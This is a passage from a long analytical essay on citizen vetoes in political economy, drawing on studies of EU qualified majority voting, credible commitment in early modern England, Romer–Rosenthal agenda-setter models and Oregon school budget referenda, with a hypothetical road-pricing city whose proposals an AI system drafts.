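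That money was wasted only if the plazas and walls were worth less than they cost. The earlier leg may have looked cheap because its neighbours put up with the noise without compensation. On the other hand, the link between a state's income and its highway costs was five times stronger after 1970, which could mean that richer residents had learned to get what they wanted at public expense. States also had little reason to refuse them, because the federal government paid 90 percent of the bill. Brooks and Liscow say they cannot tell these interpretations apart and call the citizen voice argument speculative. Wiebe (2025), in *Infrastructure costs*, reproduced their results, which held up under further checks. The rise in costs is therefore more certain, but its cause is still unresolved.

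Citizen voice is much closer to the contestation that Pettit defends than to a popular vote, in which the neighbours of I-696 would have been a tiny minority. A citizen veto by popular vote might therefore be cheaper, because officials could ignore small groups, though this would hurt those groups. It could also be more expensive if officials had to offer something to half the electorate instead of to one suburb.

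### When Europe's governments gave up a veto

In June 1985, the leaders of the countries in what is now the European Union (EU) welcomed a plan to complete a single market by the end of 1992, as CVCE's *The Commission's White Paper and proposals* records. Many of the laws this required had to pass unanimously, so any government could block them. The Single European Act, a treaty the governments signed in February 1986, changed this when it took effect in July 1987. Civitas' *Single European Act* describes how it extended *qualified majority voting*, in which a large enough weighted majority can outvote a government that objects.

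Progress was quick. According to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1990), the record of the British Parliament, the governments had adopted 148 of the plan's 282 measures by June 1990. By October 1992, only 25 lacked even a provisional agreement, according to another answer (Hansard, 1992). Seven of those concerned value-added tax or other taxes, and one rights of residence. CVCE notes that the Act had kept unanimity for tax and the free movement of persons. This fits veto player theory, although tax is contentious enough to cause delays under any voting rule.

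Studies of decision speed support the same conclusion, including one by König and Heiner Schulz of 5,183 European Commission proposals from 1984 to 1995 (König 2008). Häge (2012) reviews this research and finds agreement that the possibility of a majority vote speeds up decisions. Golub (2007) thought four earlier studies had serious methodological faults, but his own analysis also found that majority voting sped up the most important types of law. He found that giving the European Parliament more power slowed them down. The Parliament result is more relevant to a citizen veto because it concerns adding a player whose consent matters. However, he also found that decisions became faster as the EU admitted new members, which is evidence against predicting delay from the number of players alone.

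The governments had endorsed the plan before they changed the voting rule, so a shared wish for a single market may explain both the new rule and the burst of lawmaking. Fritz Scharpf argued in 1988 that governments would still need to compromise and that majority voting might make little practical difference (discussed in Schulz and König 2000). They did keep compromising, and *Qualified majority voting from the Single European Act to the present day* (2018) reports that, on average, fewer than a quarter of the acts open to a majority vote passed with any government voting against or abstaining.

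That figure does not show that the rule had no effect. A government that knows it can lose a vote has a reason to settle early and less reason to hold out just for appearances. The starting date is also open to question. Golub and Ovádek's *Informal procedures, institutional change, and EU decision-making* examines an informal agreement from 1974 to return to majority voting, which most scholars believe had no effect. If it did have one, part of the change came before the Act. The speed studies could be read as giving the voting rule more credit, but the safer conclusion is that it helped governments that already wanted roughly the same thing.

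### Vetocracy

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama coined the word *vetocracy* for a system in which so many people can block decisions that nobody has enough power to make them. He thinks excessive vetoes have made American government less effective. Other critics blame them for the high cost of housing and infrastructure in many American states and cities. The usual historical warning is the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, where a single member could veto parliament's decisions.

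Critics of vetoes usually claim both that vetoes reduce change and that citizens are worse off as a result. The evidence that vetoes reduce change is fairly good, provided that the people who hold them can actually stop a decision and want something different from everyone else. The evidence of harm is much weaker. The fall in the share of bills passing the US Congress from about 7 percent to 2 percent, which critics often cite, proves little because members can introduce bills they never expect to pass and leaders can pack dozens of measures into one law.

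Evidence from rich countries also weakens the broad version of the claim. These countries have parliaments, courts and independent agencies, yet 84 percent of their attempted business reforms took effect. Brooks and Liscow found no other country, in any period, that spent as much on a mile of highway as the United States did in the mid-1980s and early 1990s. This suggests that something more specific than the number of vetoes, possibly the country's reliance on lawsuits, drove up American costs.

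### From coalition parties to voters

If voters in the road-pricing city disagreed with the council as much as the most distant parties in a West European coalition disagree with each other, and behaved like a coalition party, the city would make roughly a third fewer reforms than if voters and council agreed. If the voters' views instead fell between those of the existing veto players, the number of reforms would hardly change. These estimates are the most we can draw from the West European figures, and they cover only the number of reforms.

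Voters cannot bargain over the terms of a policy, so they might block more change than a party would. But they also have no rivals to embarrass before an election, which might lead them to block less.

Compensation would also work differently in a referendum. In the model of Djankov and his co-authors, compensating each additional loser makes every veto point a little less likely to object. In a referendum, compensation changes the result only if it brings opposition below half. If 60 percent of voters would lose from the charge and everyone votes on that basis, compensating a tenth of the losers leaves 54 percent against it, and the scheme still fails. Compensating a fifth leaves 48 percent against, and it passes. After that, officials have no electoral reason to compensate the remaining losers, however large their losses.

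False vetoes can't be told apart from correct ones in any of these studies. Angelova and colleagues counted reforms without judging them. Djankov and colleagues used scores for how business-friendly each country's rules were, and a country's score fell after 11 percent of the successful reforms. Someone who shares that standard might wish a veto had stopped some of those reforms, while a trade unionist might wish it had stopped different ones.

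AI drafting could also bring voters more proposals, both good and bad. In the same model, politicians sometimes propose harmful reforms because the proposal itself wins them support, though the effort of preparing one partly deters them. An AI system would remove much of that effort. The failure rates in these studies come from governments that had to choose which reforms were worth the effort of drafting.

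## What do vetoes give in return?

Besides stopping bad proposals, vetoes can benefit citizens in two ways. They can make a government's promises easier to believe, because they make it harder for the government to reverse its policies. They may also lead to better proposals, since a drafter who needs someone's consent has a reason to write a proposal that person will accept.

### Promises that become tempting to break

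Suppose the road-pricing city needs a depot for electric buses. A bus company can build one for €20 million and run it for €1 million a year. The city promises to pay €4 million a year for ten years, which would give the company a profit of €10 million, ignoring interest. But once the depot exists, the city could cut the payment to €1.2 million a year and spend the savings on schools. The company would keep the depot open, because the payment would still cover the running costs and closing would not recover the €20 million. If the company foresees this, it won't build the depot, and both sides will lose a deal that would have benefited them.

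Economists call this problem *time inconsistency*. The plan that is best at the outset stops being best once people have acted on it. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Kydland and Prescott showed that this can happen even when everyone agrees on society's goals and officials know exactly what their policies will do. In one of their examples, it is best that nobody builds houses on a flood plain, but once houses are there, it is best to protect them with dams. People who expect the dams will build the houses unless a law forbids it. In later work on taxation, they noted that a government that recalculates its best tax plan after the first period will want to depart from the original. They shared the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics partly for this insight.

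Kydland and Prescott's 1977 paper argued against planning an economy with optimal control theory, a technique for choosing the best action at each moment given the current situation. An AI system that redrafted policy every month to suit the latest data would do much the same thing. Their reasoning, though not about AI, suggests that the better such a system is at finding improvements, the less a bus company can rely on its contract.

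A veto helps protect a promise if its holder would lose when the promise is broken. If the city can change the contract only with the consent of the pension fund that lent the money for the depot, the company can expect its €4 million. A veto held by voters is less reliable because most of them would also gain from the cut, though they might oppose it if they worried about scaring off the next investor.

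### How lenders came to trust the English Crown

In 1617, James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent interest. A year later, he paid the interest, refused to repay the principal and made the lenders renew the loan. They waited until 1628 for their money. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) uses loans like this one to explain what changed after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when William and Mary replaced James II on the throne. From then on, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan. Parliament represented wealthy people, who had good reason to refuse. The king could no longer dismiss judges who displeased him, and he knew that Parliament had removed a king before.

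Lenders responded quickly. Government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14 percent in the early 1690s to 3 percent by the 1730s. Heavier borrowing would normally push the rate up, so North and Weingast conclude that lenders saw much less risk in dealing with the government.

The political scientist David Stasavage thinks this account leaves out who held the vetoes. In *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe* (2002), he accepts that extra veto points make promises more credible on average, but argues that they are neither necessary nor sufficient for credibility. Landowners filled most of the seats in both houses of Parliament, and they could have lowered their own land tax by defaulting on the debt. He credits the Whig party with preventing a default. The party allied financiers, who made up only 10 to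 15 percent of the House of Commons, with landowners who wanted the financiers' support on religion and foreign policy.

Lenders seem to have watched elections as closely as the constitution. In 1710, the Tories, the Whigs' rivals, took over the government and won a landslide in the Commons. Shares in the Bank of England, which had lent heavily to the government, fell by 20 percent between July and early November, and the government had to pay more for new loans. Rates dropped again once the Whigs controlled both houses in 1715. Stasavage estimates that rates were about two percentage points lower under full Whig control than under full Tory control. His estimate rests on few loans, and the return of peace explains part of the fall after 1715. Still, the constitution was the same under both parties, so it cannot explain the rise in borrowing costs in 1710. In a book on the subject, Stasavage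 gives the Whig party as much credit as the constitutional changes for Britain's improved access to finance.

He also shows how a veto can lead to a broken promise when the reversion point is not the status quo. If revenue falls short and the veto players can't agree to raise taxes or cut spending, the government defaults. The road-pricing city could default in the same way. If traffic fell and the city needed a higher road charge to pay the bus company, voters who rejected the increase would leave the company unpaid, perhaps without intending to.

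### Measuring constraints across countries

Henisz (2000), in *The Institutional Environment for Economic Growth*, built an index for testing the commitment argument across many countries. The index runs from 0, for a ruler nobody can block, towards 1. He derives the scores from a model like Tsebelis's, with policies on a line from 0 to 1. Since he doesn't know the players' ideal points, he treats every ordering of those points as equally likely.

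With a ruler and one independent legislature, he places the two ideal points and the status quo at ¼, ½ and ¾, which gives six possible orderings. In two of them, the status quo lies between the players and nothing can change, so he scores the constraint as 1. In the other four, both players want to move in the same direction and agree on a range of policies half as long as the line, so the score is ½. The average is

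(1 + 1 + ½ + ½ + ½ + ½) / 6 = ⅔

Henisz then adjusts for party control. If the ruler's party holds every seat in the legislature, the legislature adds no constraint and the score falls back to 0. If the ruler's party has a majority but not every seat, he multiplies ⅔ by the approximate chance that two members picked at random come from different parties. If that chance is one in four, the score is ⅙. If the opposition controls the legislature, he reverses the adjustment, because a united opposition constrains the ruler more than a divided one.

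Henisz calculated the index for up to 157 countries from 1960 to 1994. A rise of one standard deviation in the index, roughly the gap between El Salvador and Taiwan, was associated with annual economic growth 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points higher, depending on the statistical method. Over twenty years, that would leave a country about 10 to 20 percent richer. Productivity growth in Poland and Argentina became steadier after they adopted strong constraints on the executive. Later estimates in *Institutions, Volatility, and Investment* suggest that without this steadier growth, the two countries would have attracted less than half as much investment.

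These figures mostly measure the difference between an unchecked ruler and a checked one, not the value of a citizen veto. The largest improvements in his data came from countries becoming democracies. In the index, the first independent check on a ruler raises the score from 0 to 0.67, the second to 0.80, the third to 0.87 and the fourth to 0.90. A democracy that already has a strong legislature and independent courts would therefore gain only a few hundredths of a point by giving voters a veto, and less if voters usually agreed with the legislature.

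Henisz admits that constraints can lock in bad policies, citing German labour-market rules and Brazilian public finances. His estimate is an average across countries where vetoes protected good policies and countries where they protected bad ones. Some of the benefit credited to vetoes may also come from the broad accountability that accompanies them. Hicken, Satyanath and Sergenti found that, after a crisis forced countries to devalue their currencies, the recovery of growth depended more consistently on how broad a group the chief executive answered to than on obstacles to policy change. A citizen veto might provide both the obstacle and the accountability, since officials would have to answer to the whole electorate for each measure, but this is a guess.

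### Reforms that vetoes helped along

An extra veto can't enlarge the winset, but Gehlbach and Malesky (2007), in *The Role of Veto Players in Economic Reform*, point out that it can change which policy the players choose from it. If the city council decides alone, it introduces its ideal charge of €1. Now suppose the mayor, who would like €5, gains a veto and the right to draft the proposal. The council prefers any charge below €2 to free entry, so the mayor proposes just under €2 and the council accepts. Adding the second veto player has nearly doubled the size of the reform. It has also made the reform safer, because the mayor can block a later return to €1.

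This works only if everyone wants to move policy in the same direction and the new veto player both wants the most change and drafts the policy. Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union after communism came close to meeting these conditions, because most politicians agreed that the planned economy could not continue but disagreed about how far to go. Gehlbach and Malesky compared 24 of these countries, using Henisz's index and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development's yearly reform scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Where reform had hardly begun, a one-standard-deviation rise in veto players was associated with about two more points of change a year, compared with an average change of 3.8 points. The effect shrank as reform progressed and turned negative at a score somewhere between 43 and 51.

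The turning point came later for reforms that few people opposed. From their estimates, it was about 72 for opening up trade and 83 for selling off shops and small businesses, compared with about 40 for restructuring large enterprises and 44 for banking. This fits their explanation that agreement on the direction of change mattered, although they warn that the scores for different reforms may not be comparable.

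Their first argument does not support a citizen veto, because voters cannot draft. But the published version, *The Contribution of Veto Players to Economic Reform* (2010), offers another explanation for the same pattern. Special interests often profit from a half-finished reform, and extra veto players weaken their power to keep it unfinished. In the published model, multiple veto players also make reversals less likely. Keefer (2001), in *Banking Crises and the Effect of Political Checks and Balances on Special Interest Influence*, likewise finds that more veto players give politicians less reason to make deals with special interests, though the effect weakens as the money at stake grows.

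This argument could apply to voters. A car-park owner who wants the city to exempt his customers from the road charge might win over a few councillors, but he could hardly make a private deal with half the electorate. He could still pay for a campaign. The post-communist data cover parties and institutions, not voters, and cannot show which explanation is right.

### Can a government be both steady and flexible?

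A country may not have to choose between keeping its promises and responding to events, even if vetoes make promises credible by making change difficult. Tommasi, Scartascini and Stein (2010) argue this in *Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs*, an Inter-American Development Bank working paper. They call a policy adaptable if it responds properly to economic shocks, and stable if it does not change for other reasons. A policy could be both. For example, a government might raise the bus subsidy when fuel prices double and leave it alone when a new mayor takes office.

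They think Chile is better than Argentina at both stability and adaptability. Across countries, they found no sign that stability reduced adaptability, after allowing for income, region and the origins of each legal system. They also did not find that countries with more veto players, measured by Henisz's index, adapted less well. This is limited evidence, because many other things affect how well a country adapts and could hide real harm from vetoes.

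Tommasi and his co-authors also use two models to show how more vetoes could make policy more adaptable. In one, three parties want different policies over two periods. Only parties with a seat at the table have a veto, and seats are assigned at random in each period. The parties at the table can fix a policy so that nobody can change it in the second period, even after a shock. With two seats, each party at the table has a one-in-three chance of losing its seat, so it may prefer to fix the policy. With three seats, every party knows it will have a seat in the second period, so none wants to lose the ability to adjust.

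A permanent citizen veto would guarantee voters a say in later decisions. Residents who know they can refuse a higher road charge in five years have less reason to demand a cap in the city's charter now. This seems to me the most promising part of the argument for citizen vetoes, but a veto would not reassure officials who expect voters to side with their opponents.

In the other model, parties repeatedly share a budget, and the efficient choice each time is to give the money to whichever group a shock makes most productive. The negotiating parties could keep the money for themselves, but with more of them, each would get a smaller share, so breaking the agreement becomes less attractive than continuing to cooperate. It is harder to see how this would work with a million voters who do not negotiate with one another or remember what each did last time.

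### Paying for consent with quality

Someone who wants a policy to pass can offer a compromise or improve it in ways that everyone likes. Hirsch and Shotts (2025), in *Veto Players and Policy Development*, model the second possibility together with the first. A policy has a position *y* on the usual line and a quality *q*, which might stand for lower costs or better administration. In the road-pricing city, quality could mean cameras that read number plates correctly and buses that connect with trains. A player whose ideal position is *x* gets

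*q* − (*x* − *y*)²

from the policy. Everyone values quality equally, but whoever drafts the policy has to pay for it in advance, whether or not the policy passes.

Suppose entry to the city is free, which puts the status quo at 0 with no quality, and the council's ideal is also 0. The AI and its officials propose a €2.50 charge, at 0.5 on the line. The council gets 0 from free entry and *q* − 0.25 from the charge, so a quality of 0.25 is just enough to win its consent. The council gains nothing, because the officials have no reason to offer more quality than that.

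If we add a veto player at −0.2, who would like the city to pay drivers €1, that player is 0.2 from free entry and 0.7 from the proposed charge. To make up the difference, the scheme needs a quality of 0.7² − 0.2², or 0.45. The council benefits from the extra quality that the veto player demanded.

| Who must consent | Quality needed for a €2.50 charge | Council's gain |
|---|---|---|
| The council alone | 0.25 | 0 |
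| The council and a veto player at −0.2 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| The council and a veto player at −0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The table holds the charge at €2.50, but officials who had to produce all that quality might lower the charge or give up. The council therefore might not want the most stubborn veto player, even though the table favors one. Suppose the proposer's ideal is 1 and producing each unit of quality lowers its payoff by 3. In the version of the model with a single drafter, the proposer's best position is one-third of its own ideal plus two-thirds of the veto player's.

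| Veto player's ideal | Charge proposed | Quality | Council's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra veto player | €1.67 | 0.11 | 0 |
| −0.2 | €1.00 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| −0.4 | €0.33 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| −0.5 | No proposal | None | 0 |

The veto player at −0.5, who had seemed the most valuable, now prevents any scheme from being drafted. The gains from the other veto players are also much smaller than before.

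Voters could be in either position in this model. If the median citizen's ideal is 0 and hers is the only consent the officials need, she is in the first row. Her veto saves her from the €5 charge with no quality that the proposer would otherwise impose, but leaves her no better off than under free entry. If she is at −0.2 and the council is at 0, her demands benefit the council and everyone else who wants a higher charge than she does. She is still no better off, because the officials give her just enough to vote "Yes".

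The full model has a drafter and a veto player on each side, and the two drafters compete to write the policy. If the drafters' ideals are −1 and 1 and quality still costs 3, a council at 0 can expect a gain of about 0.14 without any veto players, because each drafter has to outdo the other. This is larger than any gain in the table. When the status quo is exactly 0, adding veto players always leaves this council worse off.

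Vetoes can help when the status quo favours one side. Suppose the city subsidises parking by €1.75 a trip, which puts the status quo at −0.35, and there are veto players at −0.4 and 0.4. The drafter who wants a road charge dislikes the subsidy enough to put in the effort to develop a good scheme, and the veto player at −0.4 will accept nothing less. The council's result is about 0.21, compared with 0.14 from open competition. The other drafter stays out because beating this scheme would take too much effort. Hirsch and Shotts therefore warn against treating a lack of rival proposals as proof that politics has broken down.

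Hirsch and Shotts find, partly by proof and partly by computation, that moderate veto players hurt a centrist decision-maker by weakening competition between drafters. Somewhat extreme players can help if the status quo is far enough from the centre. Very extreme players can stop anyone from drafting, and if the model's cost of quality exceeds about 3.68 per unit, they leave the centrist worse off wherever the status quo lies. Hirsch and Shotts use the centrist's gain to predict which rules an institution will choose, not to measure what is good for society.

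They think the model fits the history of the United States Senate, where it usually takes 60 of 100 votes to end debate on a major bill. Since the 1970s, the senators whose votes decide whether a bill reaches 60 have moved further apart. Over the same period, both parties at first drafted serious bills, then the majority did most of the drafting, and then gridlock became frequent. The model would explain this sequence, but so would other accounts of a Senate that was becoming more divided.

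### If AI makes quality cheap

Hirsch and Shotts do not discuss AI, so applying their model to it is an extrapolation. Suppose an AI system could test thousands of bus timetables overnight, and this cut the cost of quality from 3 to 2.1, close to the lowest value the model allows. With free entry as the status quo, a veto player would have to be at about −0.91, instead of −0.5, to stop the proposer from drafting anything. In the single-drafter case, the veto player at −0.5, who blocked every scheme when the cost was 3, would bring the council a gain of 0.21. On this reasoning, a lower cost of quality would reduce gridlock and make some demanding vetoes more useful.

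The median citizen at 0 would not share in this if only she had to consent. The proposer would use the cheaper quality to win her vote for a charge of €2.38 instead of €1.67, leaving her exactly as well off as under free entry. She would do better if someone else could also draft policy. With two competing drafters and no veto players, the expected gain at the centre rises from 0.14 to 0.31 when the cost falls to 2.1. Giving opposition parties and the drivers' association the same AI tools as city officials might therefore help the median citizen more than a veto alone would.

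If raising a proposal's quality took so little effort that the officials gained from doing it anyway, they would do it without pressure from a veto. The model does not cover that case. It also assumes that veto players can see how good a proposal is. If voters can't tell whether the cameras will work, officials could have the AI write a more persuasive leaflet and leave the cameras as they are.

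## What happens when citizens reject a proposal?

When voters reject a proposal, the policy that applies in its place is called the reversion point. The worse they find it, the more they lose by voting "No", and if it is bad enough, they will accept almost any alternative. Whoever sets the reversion point therefore holds much of the power that a veto seems to give voters.

### The worse the alternative, the weaker the veto

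*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models public spending votes in which an official, such as a school superintendent, wants the largest possible budget and makes voters a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Nobody else can put a budget on the ballot. The official knows exactly what the voters want, and the law fixes what happens if they reject the offer.

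The same reasoning applies to the road-pricing city, where the median citizen again wants a charge of €1.50 (0.3 on the line) and the officials want €5 (1). If the reversion point *r* is below 0.3, she accepts anything between *r* and 0.6 − *r*. A negative *r* means the city pays drivers, perhaps because an old bylaw requires it to subsidise parking whenever it has no road charge.

| Policy after a "No" | Citizen accepts | Result | Distance from her ideal |
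|---|---|---|---|
| €2.50 parking subsidy (−0.5) | −0.5 to 1.1 | €5 charge | €3.50 |
| Free entry (0) | 0 to 0.6 | Just under €3 | €1.50 |
| €1 charge (0.2) | 0.2 to 0.4 | Just under €2 | €0.50 |
| €1.50 charge (0.3) | No change | Stays at €1.50 | None |
| €2.50 charge (0.5) | 0.1 to 0.5 | Stays at €2.50 | €1 |

In the first row, the citizen would veto a €6 charge, but the officials don't want €6, so they get the charge they would have imposed if she had no veto. In the last row, she would like a lower charge, but the officials will never propose one and she can't propose it herself.

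A harsh reversion point also makes rejections rarer, so a low rejection rate can be a bad sign. Suppose a scheme would leave residents €15 million a year worse off than today, but a "No" would end all bus services and cost them €20 million. Sensible voters would approve the scheme. The city would record no false vetoes, but only because the threat of losing the buses had also prevented a correct one.

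In Romer and Rosenthal's example, a highway department asks voters to pay for replacing a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement the department can get them to approve. Yet if a new bridge is worth building at all, its best size doesn't depend on the condition of the old one. They also reach a conclusion they call seemingly perverse. Most voters may be better off if officials can levy some tax without asking them, because officials who need approval for every cent can threaten to provide no service.

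### Oregon's school budgets

Oregon was a good place to test the model because its voters decided school budgets and its law gave each school district a different reversion point. Without a vote, a district could levy roughly a base linked to its 1916 spending, plus 6 percent growth a year. A base of $1,000 would have grown to about $24,600 by 1971. Portland's was so large that the school board usually held no vote. Many other districts had a base of zero, and a "No" there could close the schools. Current superintendents had not chosen these bases, so differences between them were less likely to reflect what a district wanted to spend.

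Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 districts that voted on budgets in 1971. They estimated that the threat of closure took effect when the reversion budget fell below about $211 per student. Districts just below that level proposed budgets 14.3 percent higher than districts just above it, after controlling for income, taxes and family size, though the estimate has an error range of about 4 to 25 percent. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley (1987), in *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions*, report a similar figure, about 15 percent, from earlier work on Oregon. They also report that districts that held no vote spent over 99 percent of what the law allowed, as the model predicts for officials who want the largest budget they can get.

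Voters' beliefs about the reversion point seem to have mattered as much as the law. Ladha and his co-authors estimated that voters overlooked about 97 percent of the aid their schools received from the state. That aid averaged $229 per student, more than the threshold. If voters had known about it, the threat of closure would have been ineffective in nearly every district. This is a reason to have someone other than the proposer tell voters in a citizen veto what will happen if they vote "No".

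In *Political Markets, Property-Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, Stevens and Mason (1996) studied later Oregon votes, from 1981 to 1986. They also concluded that large districts used low reversion budgets (the budgets that take effect if voters reject a proposal) and the implied threat of closure to get more money than the median voter wanted to spend.

A change in the law provided another test. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" raised every district's reversion point to at least the previous year's spending, not adjusted for inflation. In *The twilight of the setter?*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal find that this sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with something worse. This makes permanent differences between districts a less likely explanation for the earlier pattern. The test is not fully independent, however, because two of the three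 researchers also devised the original model.

The model predicts that every budget will pass narrowly if officials are perfectly informed, but 42 of the 111 districts lost their first vote in 1971. In *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (1979), Romer and Rosenthal add uncertainty about turnout to the model, which can explain some defeats.

In New York, a school district that lost its budget vote could adopt a "contingency" budget, which kept the schools open but might cut extras such as sports. Romer and his co-authors examined 544 New York districts in 1975–76 and found no important difference in spending between those that fell back on this budget and those that did not. Small districts tended to pass their budgets by overwhelming margins, perhaps because officials asked for roughly what the median voter wanted. In large districts, the average vote was close to 50 percent, which suggests that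 officials asked for as much as they could get, though voters in large districts may just be more divided.

The 15 percent figure therefore comes from places where a "No" could close the schools, and a city where a "No" has milder consequences should expect a smaller effect. The extra money exceeded what the median voter wanted, but some of it may have done pupils a lot of good, so the figure does not measure waste.

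### What a "No" cost the schools

Oregon's schools closed nine times between 1976 and 1987 because voters refused to fund them, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Oregon tackles school-funding reform*. The closures, some of which lasted months, did the most harm to children, who could not vote.

The safety net, which voters approved in May 1987, was meant to end the closures. By late September, 37 of the state's 304 districts were relying on it after losing their levy votes. These districts had about 65,000 pupils, 15 percent of the state's public school enrolment. In Hillsboro, after voters rejected a $2.5 million levy, the district cut 50 teachers, let students take fewer classes and stopped funding sports, including a state championship football team. In La Grande, after voters rejected a $500,000 levy, the district ended school buses for rural students, cut band, choir and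 drama, and left teaching posts vacant.

These figures show what the schools lost, but nobody estimated what the missing lessons were worth. Taxpayers in Hillsboro also kept $2.5 million that they may have needed. The superintendent in Gresham, a suburb of Portland, complained that the safety net gave communities "a false sense of security". He may have been right, but voters who no longer feared closure may also have been rejecting budgets they had never wanted.

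Gresham had also weakened its own reversion point by saving taxpayers money. The year before, it had used supplementary funds to reduce its levy, and under the new rule that smaller levy limited what it could collect after a "No". Officials who saw this would have good reason to ask for more than they needed next time.

### When today's policy is tomorrow's reversion point

Economists call a reversion point *endogenous* if it depends on earlier decisions, as Gresham's did. Most laws work this way, since they remain in force until someone replaces them. Even temporary measures can last, such as the Barnett formula, which Britain introduced in 1978 as a stopgap for adjusting public spending in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland and has used ever since (Buisseret and Bernhardt 2017, *Dynamics of Policymaking*).

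A useful programme can be protected if rejecting a proposal leaves the previous policy in place (an endogenous reversion point). In *Mandatory versus Discretionary Spending*, Bowen, Chen and Eraslan (2014) model two parties that divide a fixed budget every year between a public good and payments to their own side. If the public good is a bus service, its funding could either stop each year unless the parties renew it, or continue at last year's level until they agree to change it. The model predicts more spending on the public good under the second rule. A party that expects to lose power has a reason to fund the buses generously now, because its opponents will need its consent to cut them.

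Both parties can expect to do better under this rule if they are patient, power changes hands often, and they mostly agree on the value of the public good. Voters with a citizen veto would be in a weaker position than these parties because they never get a turn to draft a proposal.

The same link between years can also delay good policies. Suppose entry to the city is free, today's median citizen wants a €1.50 charge, and the officials expect next year's median citizen to want €2.50. If they get a charge of just under €3 approved today, next year's median citizen will refuse any increase, so it will stay there. If they do nothing this year, she will accept almost €5. Buisseret and Bernhardt call this "stepping back to leap forward". Waiting means a year without any charge, so it makes sense only if the officials care enough about the years that follow.

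In 1969, for example, Britain's Labour government tried to weaken the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber. Labour members who wanted to abolish the chamber helped defeat the plan because they feared that a reformed House of Lords would last longer.

Opponents of change can use the opposite tactic. Officials who want to keep entry free might introduce a €1.50 charge now, so that next year's median citizen would accept at most €3.50 from their successors, instead of €5. Buisseret and Bernhardt use this idea to explain why a Conservative government extended the vote to working-class men in 1867. One historian thought the extension had postponed further reform for nearly 20 years. Such cases illustrate the model but do not test it, because the politicians also had other motives.

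Looking ahead can make voters easier to exploit. If today's median citizen votes "No", she can expect free entry this year and a charge of almost €5 next year. These miss her ideal charge of €1.50 by €1.50 and €3.50, or €5 in total. A €4 charge in both years would miss it by €2.50 each year, also €5 in total. She would therefore accept any charge up to €4, whereas a resident who thought only about this year would accept at most €3. Buisseret and Bernhardt likewise find that foresight can leave a veto holder worse off, because she cannot commit to refusing an extreme offer.

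### Why voters might refuse a good policy

Foresight can also lead to *strategic resistance*, in which voters reject a policy they would like today because it would be hard to remove later. Buisseret and Bernhardt cite a model by Wioletta Dziuda and Antoine Loeper (2016) in which today's policy becomes tomorrow's status quo and preferences can change over time. Those two features are enough to produce strategic resistance.

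Suppose a road charge would leave residents €10 million better off this year. Next year, it is equally likely to do so again or, because of a new railway line, to leave them €30 million worse off. Residents cannot repeal the charge themselves, and the officials like the revenue too much to propose repeal.

| Residents' choice | This year | Next year, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a charge they cannot repeal | €10m | −€10m | €0 |
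| Reject it, then decide again next year | €0 | €5m | €5m |
| Approve a charge they can repeal | €10m | €5m | €15m |

If residents cannot repeal the charge, they should reject it and see whether the railway opens, assuming that officials will offer the charge again. Their vote is sensible, even though it looks like a false veto that lost €10 million when judged on the first year alone. The loss comes from a rule that lets residents reject a policy but not repeal it. The same residents would support the charge if they could force a vote on repeal.

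It is unclear how often voters reason like this. The Oregon evidence does not suggest that they make detailed calculations about future reversion points, since most of them seem to have been unaware of state aid. A simpler version, such as "once they bring this in, we'll never get rid of it", requires much less knowledge and could have the same effect.

Voters also need to expect something to change before they have a strategic reason to resist a proposal. In Buisseret and Bernhardt's model, a centrist who is certain to keep the veto and whose preferences stay fixed accepts the same proposals whether or not she looks ahead. Voters would therefore have more reason to resist an AI system's proposals on subjects where conditions change quickly than on stable ones.

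### Who should bear the cost of a "No"?

Suppose the road-pricing city already charges €1, which pays for night buses, and prices have risen by 20 percent since it set the charge. The officials still want €5, and the median citizen still wants €1.50. The city could choose among four rules for what happens after a rejection.

| Rule after a "No" | Reversion point | Resulting charge | Who bears most of the cost of a "No" |
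|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old charge | €1 | Just under €2 | Bus passengers, gradually |
| Raise the old charge with prices | €1.20 | Just under €1.80 | Drivers, who pay 20 cents more |
| Adopt the officials' second draft | €4.90 | €4.90 | Drivers, who pay almost the full charge |
| Let the power to charge lapse | Free entry | Just under €3 | Bus passengers, immediately |

Keeping the old policy is the obvious choice when citizens reject a proposal, but a fixed budget buys less each year, a flaw that Oregon's safety net also had. If voters reject every new charge for a decade, the night buses will slowly disappear without anyone having voted to cut them.

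Indexing the old policy (adjusting it automatically) avoids the slow decline and gives officials less to threaten voters with. The rate of increase has to be chosen carefully, because a base that grows by 6 percent a year doubles about every twelve years. Education Week (1989) reported that Oregon's legislature asked voters that year to give up-to-date tax bases to the 100 districts that had none. These bases would have let funding grow by up to 6 percent a year without a vote, while the existing safety net held those districts to the previous year's level after a "No". But if an indexed charge rises above what the median citizen wants, her veto can't bring it down (the last row of the first table).

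A second-ranked draft, adopted if voters reject the first, may be a useful compromise, and an AI system could produce one with little extra work. But if officials choose the second draft, they can make it almost identical to the first, so that voters are choosing between a charge of €5 and one of €4.90. They could also make it bad enough to frighten voters into accepting the first.

Letting opponents write the second draft would work better in theory. If the drivers' association demanded that the city pay drivers €1, the median citizen would accept a charge of up to €4 to avoid it. If the association proposed €1.50, no proposal from the officials could beat it. The association would have a strong reason to be moderate. None of the Oregon or New York districts used such a rule, so there is no comparable evidence on whether opponents would moderate their proposals in practice. Voters would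 also lose the option of keeping things as they are, which matters if both drafts are bad.

Letting authority lapse puts the most pressure on voters and does the most immediate harm to people who depend on the service. Romer and Rosenthal warned about this pressure in 1978, when Congress was considering a bill to review federal programmes from a base of zero at least every five years. The bill was meant to eliminate unnecessary programmes, but an agency running an essential one could have asked for more money, knowing that legislators would not let its budget fall to zero. The same objection applies to laws that expire, at least where the proposer alone drafts the renewal.

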